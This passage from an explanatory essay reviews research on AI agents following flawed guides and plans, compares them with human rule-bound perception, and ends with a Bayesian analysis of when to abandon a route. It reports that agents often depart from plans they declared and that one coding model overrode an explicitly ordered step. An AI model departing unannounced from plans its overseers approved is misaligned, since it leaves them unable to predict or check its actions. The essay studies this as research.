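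The row for misaligned routes averages several changes, including a change of season, pedestrians who block the way and roadworks. Roadworks are the closest match to the closed footbridge. When the guide is a list of exact moves, such as "move forward 3 tiles", the results with roadworks are much worse than the average. GPT-4o-mini fell from 94% on open roads to 16% with roadworks, Qwen-3-14B from 99% to 6%, Llama-3-70B from 90% to 5%, and Qwen-3-235B from 97% to 10%. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini, which fell from 100% to 82%.

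An agent given a list of exact moves can succeed without observing its surroundings, so its success doesn't show how well it can navigate on its own. Without a guide, the four models whose performance collapsed reached the destination at most 32% of the time. Some of their failures at the roadworks may therefore come from poor navigation after leaving the route rather than from persisting with it.

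### Comparing agents with people

Fu and colleagues conclude that people, unlike agents, are generally robust to bad guidance, but their figures only partly support this. In navigation, people's scores fell from 96% to 72% with an incorrect guide, the same level as GPT-4.1-mini. In the game, people did better with vague guides (83%) than with perfect ones (61%). Fu and colleagues suggest that a poor guide makes people pay more attention, but with five participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

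People and models differed most clearly in the game with a wrong crafting recipe, where people succeeded 44% of the time and no model did better than 26%. The error was easy to fix, since the agent could use a command at any point to list all the correct recipes. GPT-4.1-mini, which handled the roadworks so well, succeeded in only 12% of these games, the lowest score of the five models, so being good at one kind of conflict evidently doesn't carry over to another.

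Fu and colleagues also tried Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a critique of its failed attempt and then starts again, up to three times in all. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate with a wrong recipe stayed at 12%. In the other settings, Reflexion raised it by a few percentage points at most.

All five models are small or medium-sized and date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the strongest current models. The large gap between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini at the roadworks shows how quickly a particular weakness can shrink.

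### Web tasks with missing steps or late pages

The fourth setting consists of 450 tasks on imitations of real websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. Here the guides come from recordings of Fu and colleagues doing the tasks, and they tested only GPT-4o. On the forum it succeeded in 87% of tasks with the full guide, 37% when one step was missing, and 11% with no guide. The guide mattered less in the shop, where the corresponding figures were 62%, 39% and 32%.

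When Fu and colleagues removed half the steps from the guide for forum tasks, the agent sometimes did worse than with no guide. An agent following the incomplete guide may look for a button that only appears after one of the missing steps, whereas an agent with no guide has to examine the page to decide what to do next.

In one web test, the guide is correct and the agent's action works, but the page the agent sees lags two to five steps behind. The agent should wait, or trust the guide a little longer. Success on the forum fell from 87% to 35%, about as much as when the guide was missing a step. Since the same model did badly both when the guide was wrong and when the observation was out of date, making it more sceptical of guides would not have fixed both problems.

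### Noticing a flaw without recovering

Fu and colleagues describe two failures in detail. In the first, the agent follows directions written in summer, which tell it to turn left after it sees green firs behind it to the left and a dense cluster of red bushes. The agent arrives in winter and sees the firs in the right place and a dense cluster of bushes, all covered in snow. It writes that it sees firs and dense bushes, but they are snow-covered, and that it should go further until the target pattern appears. It then walks past the turn.

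In the second, the agent's guide tells it to harvest crops at the farm. The tomatoes are ripe, but the corn needs a few more days, and the agent recognises that it can't harvest any. It finds raw corn in stock at the shop but decides not to buy it because, according to the guide, corn comes from the farm. It plans to prepare the other ingredients and wait for the corn to ripen.

Fu and colleagues present the snow case as a failure to recognise that the guide no longer fits, and the corn case as a failure to recover. The snow case is less simple than that, because the agent did mention the snow but failed at the separate task of working out why the guide didn't match what it saw. It attributed the mismatch to its own position, as though it had not yet reached the turn. That explanation is reasonable in general and would have been correct for the robot at the boathouse gate, but here the season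 explained everything the agent saw.

The agent in the kitchen got further. It knew that the farm had no usable corn and that the shop did, but it treated the farm as a requirement of the dish, when the guide named it only as a convenient place to get corn. Whoever wrote the guide would probably accept corn from the shop, but the text doesn't show which steps matter in themselves and which are only a means to an end.

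Fu and colleagues sorted the failures of GPT-4.1-mini by type. In navigation with an altered guide, the agent had not noticed the flaw in 77% of failures. That share was smaller when the environment had changed instead of the guide. In the game, the agent usually failed because the flawed guide misled it. A remedy that only helped the agent notice flaws would therefore help much more on some tasks than on others.

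### Warning the agent about its guide

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its guide may be wrong. Fu and colleagues gave the agent a hint about the kind of flaw to expect, such as misleading directions, and one worked example of recovering from it. They don't name the model they used for this test.

The warning helped only when ingredients in the kitchen had spoiled or run out by the time the agent returned, raising success from 48% to 60%. Success fell from 22% to 16% on routes with wrong distances and from 8% to 6% at the roadworks. When the cooking guide was perfect, the warning lowered success from 65% to 58% because the agent doubted correct instructions and made needless detours. On perfect routes made of exact moves, success was 90% with or without the warning. The changes of a few points may be noise, but the pattern fits the trade-off between the two errors. A general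 warning makes the agent more likely to leave the guide but no better at telling a good guide from a bad one.

Whether a warning helps may also depend on how obvious the next step is. An agent that expects missing ingredients can buy more, but one that expects wrong distances still doesn't know the right ones and has to find the turn from what it sees. Another test, in which a customer's order was ambiguous and the agent could ask about it, also suggests that it helps to give the agent a specific thing to do. Showing it an example of an agent asking raised success from 37% to 54%.

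### Coding agents and a four-step plan

MIRAGE measures whether agents succeed with a flawed plan, which doesn't show whether they followed it. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code, on real bugs that the agents had to fix in open-source projects. Most runs drew on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of such bugs. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

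SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent finds the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), edits the code (patch) and tests the result (validation). Liu and colleagues labelled every action with its phase and scored each run on three measures:

- *Phase compliance* is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- *Order compliance* is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
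- *Phase fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases that appear in the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent adds something.

The overall score is the geometric mean of phase compliance, order compliance and fidelity, which is the cube root of their product. Suppose an agent finds the faulty file, edits it and submits the result. It has carried out two of four phases, in the right order, and added nothing. Its phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. An agent that carries out all four phases in order but also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and scores about 0.93.

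Neither score measures whether the departure was sensible. Running the existing tests is good practice, and reproducing a bug is unnecessary when the bug report already identifies the faulty line. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed runs scored slightly higher for compliance than its successful ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs were significantly more compliant than failed ones.

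### Incomplete plans, extra steps and reminders

When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs but still followed default habits. Devstral-small went through most of the standard phases in order. GPT-5 mini did too, but in many runs it skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code and patched it.

Removing a single phase from the plan generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only reproduction. The incomplete plan apparently suppressed a useful habit, as if the models treated it as complete. GPT-5 mini also performed much worse when the plan left out validation, which it otherwise used to catch and correct its own faulty patches.

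This is evidence only that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. None of the plans contained false steps, and in MIRAGE a guide with false details was often better than no guide. DeepSeek-R1's results also inflate the effect. When its plan omitted the reproduction phase, the model produced malformed commands in 349 runs, so many of its failures had little to do with planning.

The standard plan sometimes caused failures too. Each model fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In repeated runs, most of these differences turned out to be chance, but between 4 and 16 bugs per model remained. Liu and colleagues inspected them and consistently found the same cause. The plan required a test that reproduces the bug, and the agent wrote a wrong one. It then patched the code repeatedly to try to pass a test that a correct patch would fail. The test result was a false observation that the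 agent had produced by following the plan. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote the right patch. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training, in which case skipping the test would do them little harm.

Adding sensible steps didn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests at the start and end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran these tests without being told, and their success hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output at the start led it to work on problems with the test setup. Telling the agents to write a summary just before submission made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1, which again produced malformed commands. This suggests that the timing of a step matters, since early text influences everything the agent does afterwards.

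Agents also overrode the order of the plan. When Liu and colleagues moved the plan's reproduction step after the patch, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. That is arguably better engineering, since a test that fails before the patch and passes afterward shows that the patch had an effect. But the model departed from an explicit instruction, probably because reproducing the bug first was its default order, which it also followed without a plan.

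Liu and colleagues got the best results from reminders. When they inserted the standard plan into the context again after every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely, while the other models' compliance stayed about the same. This supports the idea that a plan loses influence as the context grows. However, they repeated only a plan that suited the task. Repeating an outdated plan could make a model less likely to respond to observations that contradict it.

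The results may not transfer fully to harder problems. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection whose solutions the models are less likely to have seen, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models kept searching and patching without reaching validation. This comparison covers only 31 bugs because the models could solve so few.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent might follow a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* with three more recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan and then carried it out in an ordinary ReAct loop. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

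The agents kept to their plans in 12% to 25% of bug-fixing runs, depending on the model. They did so in 22% to 27% of runs on simulated household tasks, and in 28% to 45% and 42% to 68% of runs on two sets of web tasks. They kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

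The test is strict because one missed step counts as failure. An agent that carried out each step correctly 80% of the time would complete a five-step plan in order about 33% of the time and a ten-step plan about 11% of the time, even though it was no less reliable on later steps. The checking is also uncertain, because on 100 household runs the checking program agreed only weakly with two human judges, about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

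Like the compliance score for coding agents, this measure counts every departure from the plan, including those that a new observation justified. For example, a household agent that planned to search three cupboards would be right to skip the last two if it found the cup in the first. The low figures therefore don't show how many departures were mistakes, but they do show that a declared plan is a poor predictor of what an agent will do, which matters to anyone who approves the plan in advance.

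Writing a plan made little difference to success in the ReAct loop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 44% of household tasks without a plan and 48% with one. Oota and colleagues also built separate programs that send the model one part of the plan at a time, so that it can't skip ahead. The same model reached 56% with the simplest program, which follows a fixed plan. It reached 84% with a program that divides the task into subgoals, and 92% with one that tries several plans and picks the best result. For this model, keeping the steps in order accounts for only a small part of the gain. Most of it seems to come from dividing up the work and having more than one attempt.

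### Replanning after a failed step

Agents can also make a new plan when the old one fails. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied this on 104 tasks on live websites, using GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent first divides the task into subgoals. After it works on a subgoal, a language model checks the page and the list of actions to decide whether the agent has achieved it. If several attempts fail, the agent must state whether the plan can be saved. It then either continues from the last completed subgoal or writes a new plan from the beginning.

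One round of replanning raised success substantially for GPT-5 nano but very little for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revised plans resembled human-written plans less than the first ones did, but the agent completed more of their subgoals. Aghzal and colleagues infer that agents write plans better suited to a website after exploring it. The resemblance may have fallen partly because the instructions told an agent with a salvageable plan to list only the remaining steps. Success may also have risen partly because the agent had another attempt, as with the household agents that tried several plans.

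A better plan could help only to a limited extent, because the agents often failed at individual actions. Even with plans based on human annotations, GPT-5 nano completed 36% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and in about 10% of its failures it repeated the same action more than three times. In one run, it had to choose an amusement park from a menu. When the selection failed, it twice clicked the menu and retried the same selection, even though the error messages in its context were evidence that the selection would not work.

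The agents also had no way to report that something was wrong, because the system required a concrete action at every step. The robot arms that closed on empty space may have had a similar limit. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving agents an option to signal uncertainty or ask for a new plan.

In this system, replanning depends on the checker, which can be wrong. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 41. If the checker wrongly reports a failure, the agent may abandon a plan that was working. If it wrongly reports success, the agent starts the next subgoal from a page where the previous one was never completed.

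## How rules and checklists shape what people notice

*Rule-conditioned perception* means noticing or interpreting what is there according to what a rule, plan or checklist leads one to expect. For example, the agent that walked past its turn in the snow mentioned the snow but still interpreted the scene as its guide had led it to expect. People make the same kind of error, and psychologists have studied it since the 1940s by changing what a person expects while keeping the scene the same.

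Rules and checklists direct people's attention, which usually helps. A cyclist whose directions mention a red postbox will spot it sooner than one who is just looking around. Rules also save people from learning everything by trial and error. *Follow, Flex, and Flout* (2025), a review of research on rule-following, notes that people generally acquire behaviour faster from rules than from consequences, and that rules suit cases where the consequences are remote or complex, such as the benefits of giving up smoking. But if the council has removed the postbox, the cyclist may turn at a red door because the directions said to look for something red.

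### Playing cards in the wrong colour

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, briefly showed 28 students playing cards. Some cards were ordinary, and others had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise ordinary cards and 114 to recognise altered ones. They had recognised every ordinary card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about a tenth of the altered cards even at a full second.

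The students' errors are more informative than their times. All but one of the students reported an ordinary card in place of an altered one at least once, and one called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students reported in-between colours for the red spades and clubs, such as purple, brown or "black in red light". These reports are hard to explain as guesses, because people don't expect playing cards to have these colours. So expectation seems to have changed what the students saw, or remembered seeing, as well as what they chose to report.

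Some students sensed that something was wrong before they could identify it. Six complained that the symbols pointed the wrong way, which they did for the suit the students thought they saw. Four of the six later recognised the card. The other two, like the agent in the snow, noticed a mismatch but never worked out what it was.

Students recognised altered cards faster once they had experience with them. They needed 360 milliseconds if an altered card was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already recognised one altered card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with ordinary cards didn't help. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114 milliseconds, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

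Bruner and Postman concluded that people ward off the unexpected for as long as they can. But people could be slow to recognize a card that no normal pack contains without resisting it, since an observer with no aversion to surprises would also want more evidence. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one retest, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their view that the findings were inconsistent with resistance.

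### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

The expectation in the card experiment came from a lifetime of using ordinary packs, but in 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins created one within a single session. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes how he asked volunteers to imagine three jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units of water and to measure out exactly 100. The answer is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice. Several more problems had the same solution.

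Luchins then asked for 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Many volunteers used the long method. Another problem asked for 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where only the short method works (28 − 3). ChessBase's *psychological warfare and einstellung effect* reports that many people declared such a problem impossible, although a group who had not done the earlier problems solved it easily. Luchins called this the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental set.

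In the first problem, the habit wastes a few pours but still gives the right answer, as when the robot arms lifted a full carton with the motion for an empty one. In the second, the habitual method leaves 42 units, which shows that it has failed, but the volunteers still didn't look for another.

In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied the same problem in chess, where they could record where people looked. According to Scientific American, skilled players had to find the quickest checkmate in a position that allowed a well-known five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. Once they had recognised the familiar sequence, they seemed unable to find the shorter one. They did find it when the researchers moved one bishop so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, which shows that the familiar idea, rather than a lack of skill, had held them back.

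Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that chess players' first idea drew their eyes towards information consistent with it and away from the rest, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. Asking someone whether they have considered other options is therefore a weak check. The same bias makes people quick in familiar positions, so removing it altogether would slow them down there.

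### Learning under an instruction

A person who follows a wrong rule will often get feedback that contradicts it. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* (2020), a systematic review, describes how people can keep following a rule after it has stopped being accurate.

In 1986, Steven Hayes and colleagues had 55 college students press a button for points. In some periods every 18th press earned a point, so pressing fast earned the most. In others, a press earned a point only if the student had waited at least six seconds, so pressing slowly earned the most. Some students got accurate instructions about when to press quickly and slowly, while others got partly wrong instructions or none about speed. Later the points stopped altogether. Students who had worked out the right speeds on their own responded to the change. Students whose speeds could have come from the instructions responded little,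 even though both groups had seemed equally well adapted while they were still earning points.

When a rule is accurate, observers can't tell whether whoever follows it is paying attention to the results, just as the delivery robot's training score didn't show whether the robot paid attention to barriers.

In 2009, Bradley Doll and colleagues tested how false advice affects learning. Participants repeatedly chose between symbols that were rewarded with different probabilities, after being wrongly told that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. The advice continued to influence their choices even though their experience contradicted it. Doll and colleagues considered two explanations, both involving the striatum, a deep brain region that helps people learn from reward.

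In the override model, the striatum learns the true value of each symbol, but other regions that store the instruction override it when the person chooses. In the distortion model, the instruction changes the learning itself, giving more weight to outcomes that agree with it and less to those that disagree.

A simple learning rule shows how the distortion model works. Let Q be the estimated value of the advised symbol and r the outcome, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After each choice,

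Q ← Q + αk(r − Q),

where α is a small learning rate and k is the weight of the outcome. If k is always 1, Q settles around the true chance p of winning. If wins have weight g and losses have weight l, Q settles where the average upward and downward steps cancel, at

Q = pg / (pg + (1 − p)l).

Suppose the advised symbol wins 40% of the time and its rival 60%. If the learner counts the advised symbol's wins double and its losses half, its estimate for that symbol settles near 0.73, so it continues to prefer it to the rival at 0.60. An override learner could make the same choices by keeping a correct estimate of 0.40 and adding a bonus of 0.30 for the advice when it chooses. If the experimenter withdrew the advice, the override learner could switch to the rival at once, while the other learner would first have to unlearn its false estimate.

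In neural network simulations, both models reproduced the main pattern of choices. When Doll and colleagues fitted simpler mathematical models to the participants' choices, the distortion model fitted better than the rivals they tried, though a good fit to choices is indirect evidence about the brain.

Later experiments support the idea that instructions can slow learning from outcomes, but they also suggest that instructions don't affect every brain region in the same way. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people took longer to overcome inaccurate instructions when they received electrical stimulation intended to increase activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016) tested what happened when experimenters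 told participants that the cue for an unpleasant outcome had changed. Responses in the striatum reversed immediately, before any new outcome, but the amygdala, which is involved in learning about threats, did not follow the instruction. Part of the brain may therefore keep learning from outcomes even while an instruction shapes responses elsewhere.

### Reading a checklist and continuing a flight

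A checklist specifies which instrument a pilot should look at and what it should show. In a 1990 report for NASA, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied how airline crews use checklists. Pilots reported that they had sometimes looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as in the right one, and answered accordingly. For example, a pilot might look at a flap handle set to zero and see it at five degrees, the setting planned for that take-off.

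If the flaps are set correctly on 999 flights out of 1,000, a pilot who answers the checklist from habit will be wrong only once. Degani and Wiener recommended that crews answer with the actual setting instead of a word such as "checked", but a pilot can recite the usual setting from habit too. On Delta Air Lines flight 1141 in 1988, the first officer answered the flap item with the normal 15 degrees when the flaps were up, and the aircraft crashed on take-off.

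*Plan continuation error* is a related problem that develops over a longer period. A crew keeps to its original plan even though conditions have changed enough that it needs a new one, as when a thunderstorm reaches the airport before the aircraft does. Judith Orasanu and colleagues studied a set of major airline accidents that US investigators had attributed partly to crews, and found that most of the tactical decision errors were of this kind. Key Dismukes and colleagues found the same error repeatedly when they re-examined 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000.

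These crews usually saw the weather, so a missed cue is less often the problem than in the flap example. Orasanu pointed to ambiguous cues that worsen gradually, so that crews have no clear point at which to decide, and to pressures such as schedules and fuel. A crew that has landed safely in similar weather many times has also learned that continuing works. Accident files can't show how often continuing is a mistake, since crews who continued and landed safely rarely appear in them.

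### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver sounded a brief alarm, added small letters to its display, and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and doesn't account for drift caused by wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than a day as if they were GPS positions.

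The officers regularly plotted the ship's position on a chart, but they took the positions from the same receiver, so their plots agreed with the planned route however far the ship drifted. A second navigation system, Loran-C, used separate radio signals and still worked, but the officers did not compare the two systems regularly enough to notice that their positions differed.

On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer expected a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. An echo appeared on the radar about when and where he expected it, and he took it for that buoy. Glare from the sun kept him from confirming it by eye. The echo came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. He misidentified it because, according to the plan, a similar echo was due at that moment.

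The second officer then took over. He never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, none of which fitted the ship's supposed position. At about 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, some 17 miles off course, but nobody was hurt.

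The planned route was sound, but the ship had strayed from it, like the robot at the boathouse gate. The display showed a false position that matched the plan, and the officers used it to explain away the missing buoy, which was evidence that the display was wrong. The Safety Board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system, inadequate training and design, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. People monitoring automation have shown similar lapses in experiments. But the second officer may also have given the captain a false answer because admitting that he had missed the buoy would have been awkward.

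### Vision models that count from memory

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. Experimenters can test these models with pictures much like Bruner and Postman's trick cards. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked five models to count the altered feature. The models scored 100% on unaltered images but averaged 17% on altered ones, and only 2% when counting animals' legs. About 76% of their answers on the altered images matched what prior knowledge would suggest.

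Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing networks, and it could tell the leg counts apart with 95% accuracy. The information was there, so poor vision doesn't explain the models' wrong answers well. When the researchers removed the background of the images, the models' accuracy rose to 38%. As with moving the bishop in the chess problem, taking away the familiar setting made the correct answer easier to reach.

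*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) retested the idea with newer models and 554 pairs of images. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the wrong answers on altered images gave the normal count. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The higher average on altered images doesn't measure progress since 2025, because the two tests use different pictures and *CounterCount* deliberately keeps most counts small. Models defaulted to the normal count far more often when a part was missing than when one was added. Missing parts may also matter more in practice, since checklists are often meant to catch what is absent.

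Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models rely more on the image:

| Change | Models tested | Gain on altered images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 |

None of them closed more than a small part of the gap. The main tests had reasoning switched off, so they probably understate what the models can do in normal use. However, the four models tested with reasoning on improved only slightly.

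The majority answer among 25 people per image averaged 97.5% accuracy on the same altered images. A majority can be right even when many individuals are wrong. People have a clear advantage on these pictures, but in the test by Vo and colleagues, those working under time limits scored between about 45% and 96%.

### Altered medical questions

A familiar set of symptoms can create an expectation of a particular diagnosis. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". On 68 questions that a clinician had confirmed, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%.

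Bedi and colleagues changed only the list of answers, not the patient's symptoms, so a model could read every symptom correctly and still choose the least bad of the named options. They take the result as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but it is better evidence of a habit in answering exam questions than of a failure to notice something about a patient.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the card experiment because it changes the evidence. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but swaps the decisive symptoms, so that a different diagnosis is correct. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. When it had diagnosed the original correctly, it gave the old diagnosis for 52% of the altered versions and the correct one for about 29%. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro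 kept the old diagnosis in 61% of cases.

In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive symptom. In others it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away, as the second officer did with the missing buoy. Chen and colleagues also built a system that lists the patient's findings separately from its first guesses at a diagnosis, then looks up evidence to distinguish between the candidates. With the same underlying model, this lowered the rate of keeping the old diagnosis from 43% to 38%, and adding a memory of past cases lowered it to 34%. Separating observations from interpretations seems to help, though the system also did several other things.

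The test has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues chose cases where two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and language models wrote the alterations. Doctors approved 96% of a sample, but no doctors took the test in the main experiments, so how often doctors would keep the old diagnosis is unknown.

### How far the likeness goes

Chen and colleagues use Luchins's term, the Einstellung effect, for what they measured, but his volunteers had acquired their habit over the previous few problems, while the model's habit comes from training. The medical measure treats the two cases in a pair as separate inputs, so a model that "keeps" the old diagnosis can do so without having seen the first case. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), which reports another medical test of the effect, more carefully describes a "functional resemblance"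 to human biases.

A closer comparison is with where the chess players looked. Alzahrani and colleagues measured two models' attention, which is the weight a network gives each part of the image as it produces an answer. In one model the counted parts received 35% more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones, and in the other 20% more. The comparison is imperfect because the model receives the whole image at once, while a player gets little information from a square they never look at. Increasing the attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model, so low attention can account for only part of the errors.

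The language models look more like Doll's override model of learning under instruction than the distortion model, which fitted people better. The image information remains in the network, but something later in the process outweighs it. The resemblance is loose, because a classifier's ability to extract a leg count doesn't mean that the model ever formed a belief about it. The distortion model also describes values that change with each outcome, while a language model in ordinary use doesn't update its weights after each answer, so feedback can affect it only through its context.

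Earlier surprises also affect people and models differently. After seeing two or three trick cards, Bruner and Postman's students recognised the next one much faster. Vo and colleagues gave models examples of altered images, such as five-legged pumas, but the examples didn't help. Some models' answers even included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) finds that language models and inexperienced clinicians fail in similar ways when deciding what information to gather. It suggests that both may fail because they have learned mainly from complete cases, in which someone has already collected the relevant facts. Similar failures alone can't confirm this hypothesis about training.

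In the tests so far, an image or a symptom conflicts with general knowledge. A false figure caption is closer to a faulty checklist, because it is a specific text about what the reader should find. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) gave models scientific figures with altered captions. Phi-4 Multimodal repeated the false caption in 95% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 0.89 for resisting it (higher is better). The strongest models tested can therefore often rely on an image when a text contradicts it. Like MIRAGE, though, this test mainly checks whether models trust the text too much.

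## Judging whether the plan or the observation is wrong

The models that counted four legs on a five-legged puma relied too much on what they expected and too little on the image. But an agent that always trusted its camera would turn back whenever a shadow looked like an obstacle. An agent can use Bayes' rule to weigh its expectations against its observations if it knows roughly how often routes are closed and how often its sensor is wrong.

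The rule is simplest in terms of *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. At the footbridge, it is

odds of closure after a report = odds before × (chance of the report if the bridge is closed ÷ chance of the report if it is open).

The ratio in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose that 2% of the bridges on the robot's routes are closed when it arrives. Its camera software reports a barrier at 95% of closed bridges, but also at 5% of open ones. Before any report, the odds that a bridge is closed are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. After one report of a barrier, the odds are 19 to 49, a probability of about 28%.

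Most of the robot's barrier reports are false, even though its camera catches 95% of barriers, because open bridges are far more common than closed ones. In 10,000 arrivals, the robot meets 200 closed bridges and reports a barrier at 190 of them. It also meets 9,800 open bridges and reports a barrier at 490. Only 190 of its 680 reports are real.

A second independent sighting multiplies the odds by 19 again, which makes them 361 to 49, a probability of about 88%. If the second check finds no barrier, it divides the odds by 19 and the probability returns to 2%.

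### Repeated frames from one camera

For this calculation, two reports are independent if an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in the other. Frames from a single camera are not independent. If a railing's shadow causes the software to misread one frame, it will probably cause the same error in the next, a fraction of a second later.

The likelihood ratio for the second frame has to allow for this. Suppose the software repeats a correct report 99% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, so the second frame raises the probability of closure from 28% to only 30%. A robot that treated the frames as independent would put that probability above 99.9% after four frames of the same shadow.

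In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors and the defences against them. They note that object-tracking software can turn a flickering false detection into a steady one. A doubtful object may therefore look well established by the time the planner receives it.

Two different programs can also make the same mistake. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, tested two networks that draw a road map from a car's cameras. In 100 scenes where only one side of the road turned off, such as forks, one network drew a symmetrical road in about a third of the scenes and the other in 60, even though nobody was interfering with the cameras. If both networks draw a straight road at a fork, their agreement may therefore be much weaker evidence than two independent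 reports.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Whether a 28% chance of closure justifies a detour depends on what each mistake costs. Let D be the cost of a needless detour and L the loss from continuing into a closed bridge, beyond the cost of the detour that the robot would then have needed anyway. If the probability of closure is p, continuing has an expected cost of pL. Taking the detour has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, because the detour is needless only if the bridge is open. The detour is the cheaper choice when

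pL > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + L).

Suppose D is 10. If the robot could fall through a missing section of the deck, L might be 90, and the threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. One sighting is then enough reason to leave the route. If the robot would only have to turn back at the barrier, L might be 10, and the threshold is 50%. The robot should then leave the route only after a second, independent sighting.

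Adding up the losses over the 10,000 arrivals leads to the same answer. When L is 90, taking the detour after every sighting gives a total loss of 5,800, with 4,900 from needless detours and 900 from the ten barriers that the camera misses. Ignoring the camera gives a loss of 18,000. When L is 10, the total is 5,000 with the detours and 2,000 if the camera is ignored.

With L at 90, about 72% of the robot's detours are unwarranted departures, even though it is following the cheaper rule.

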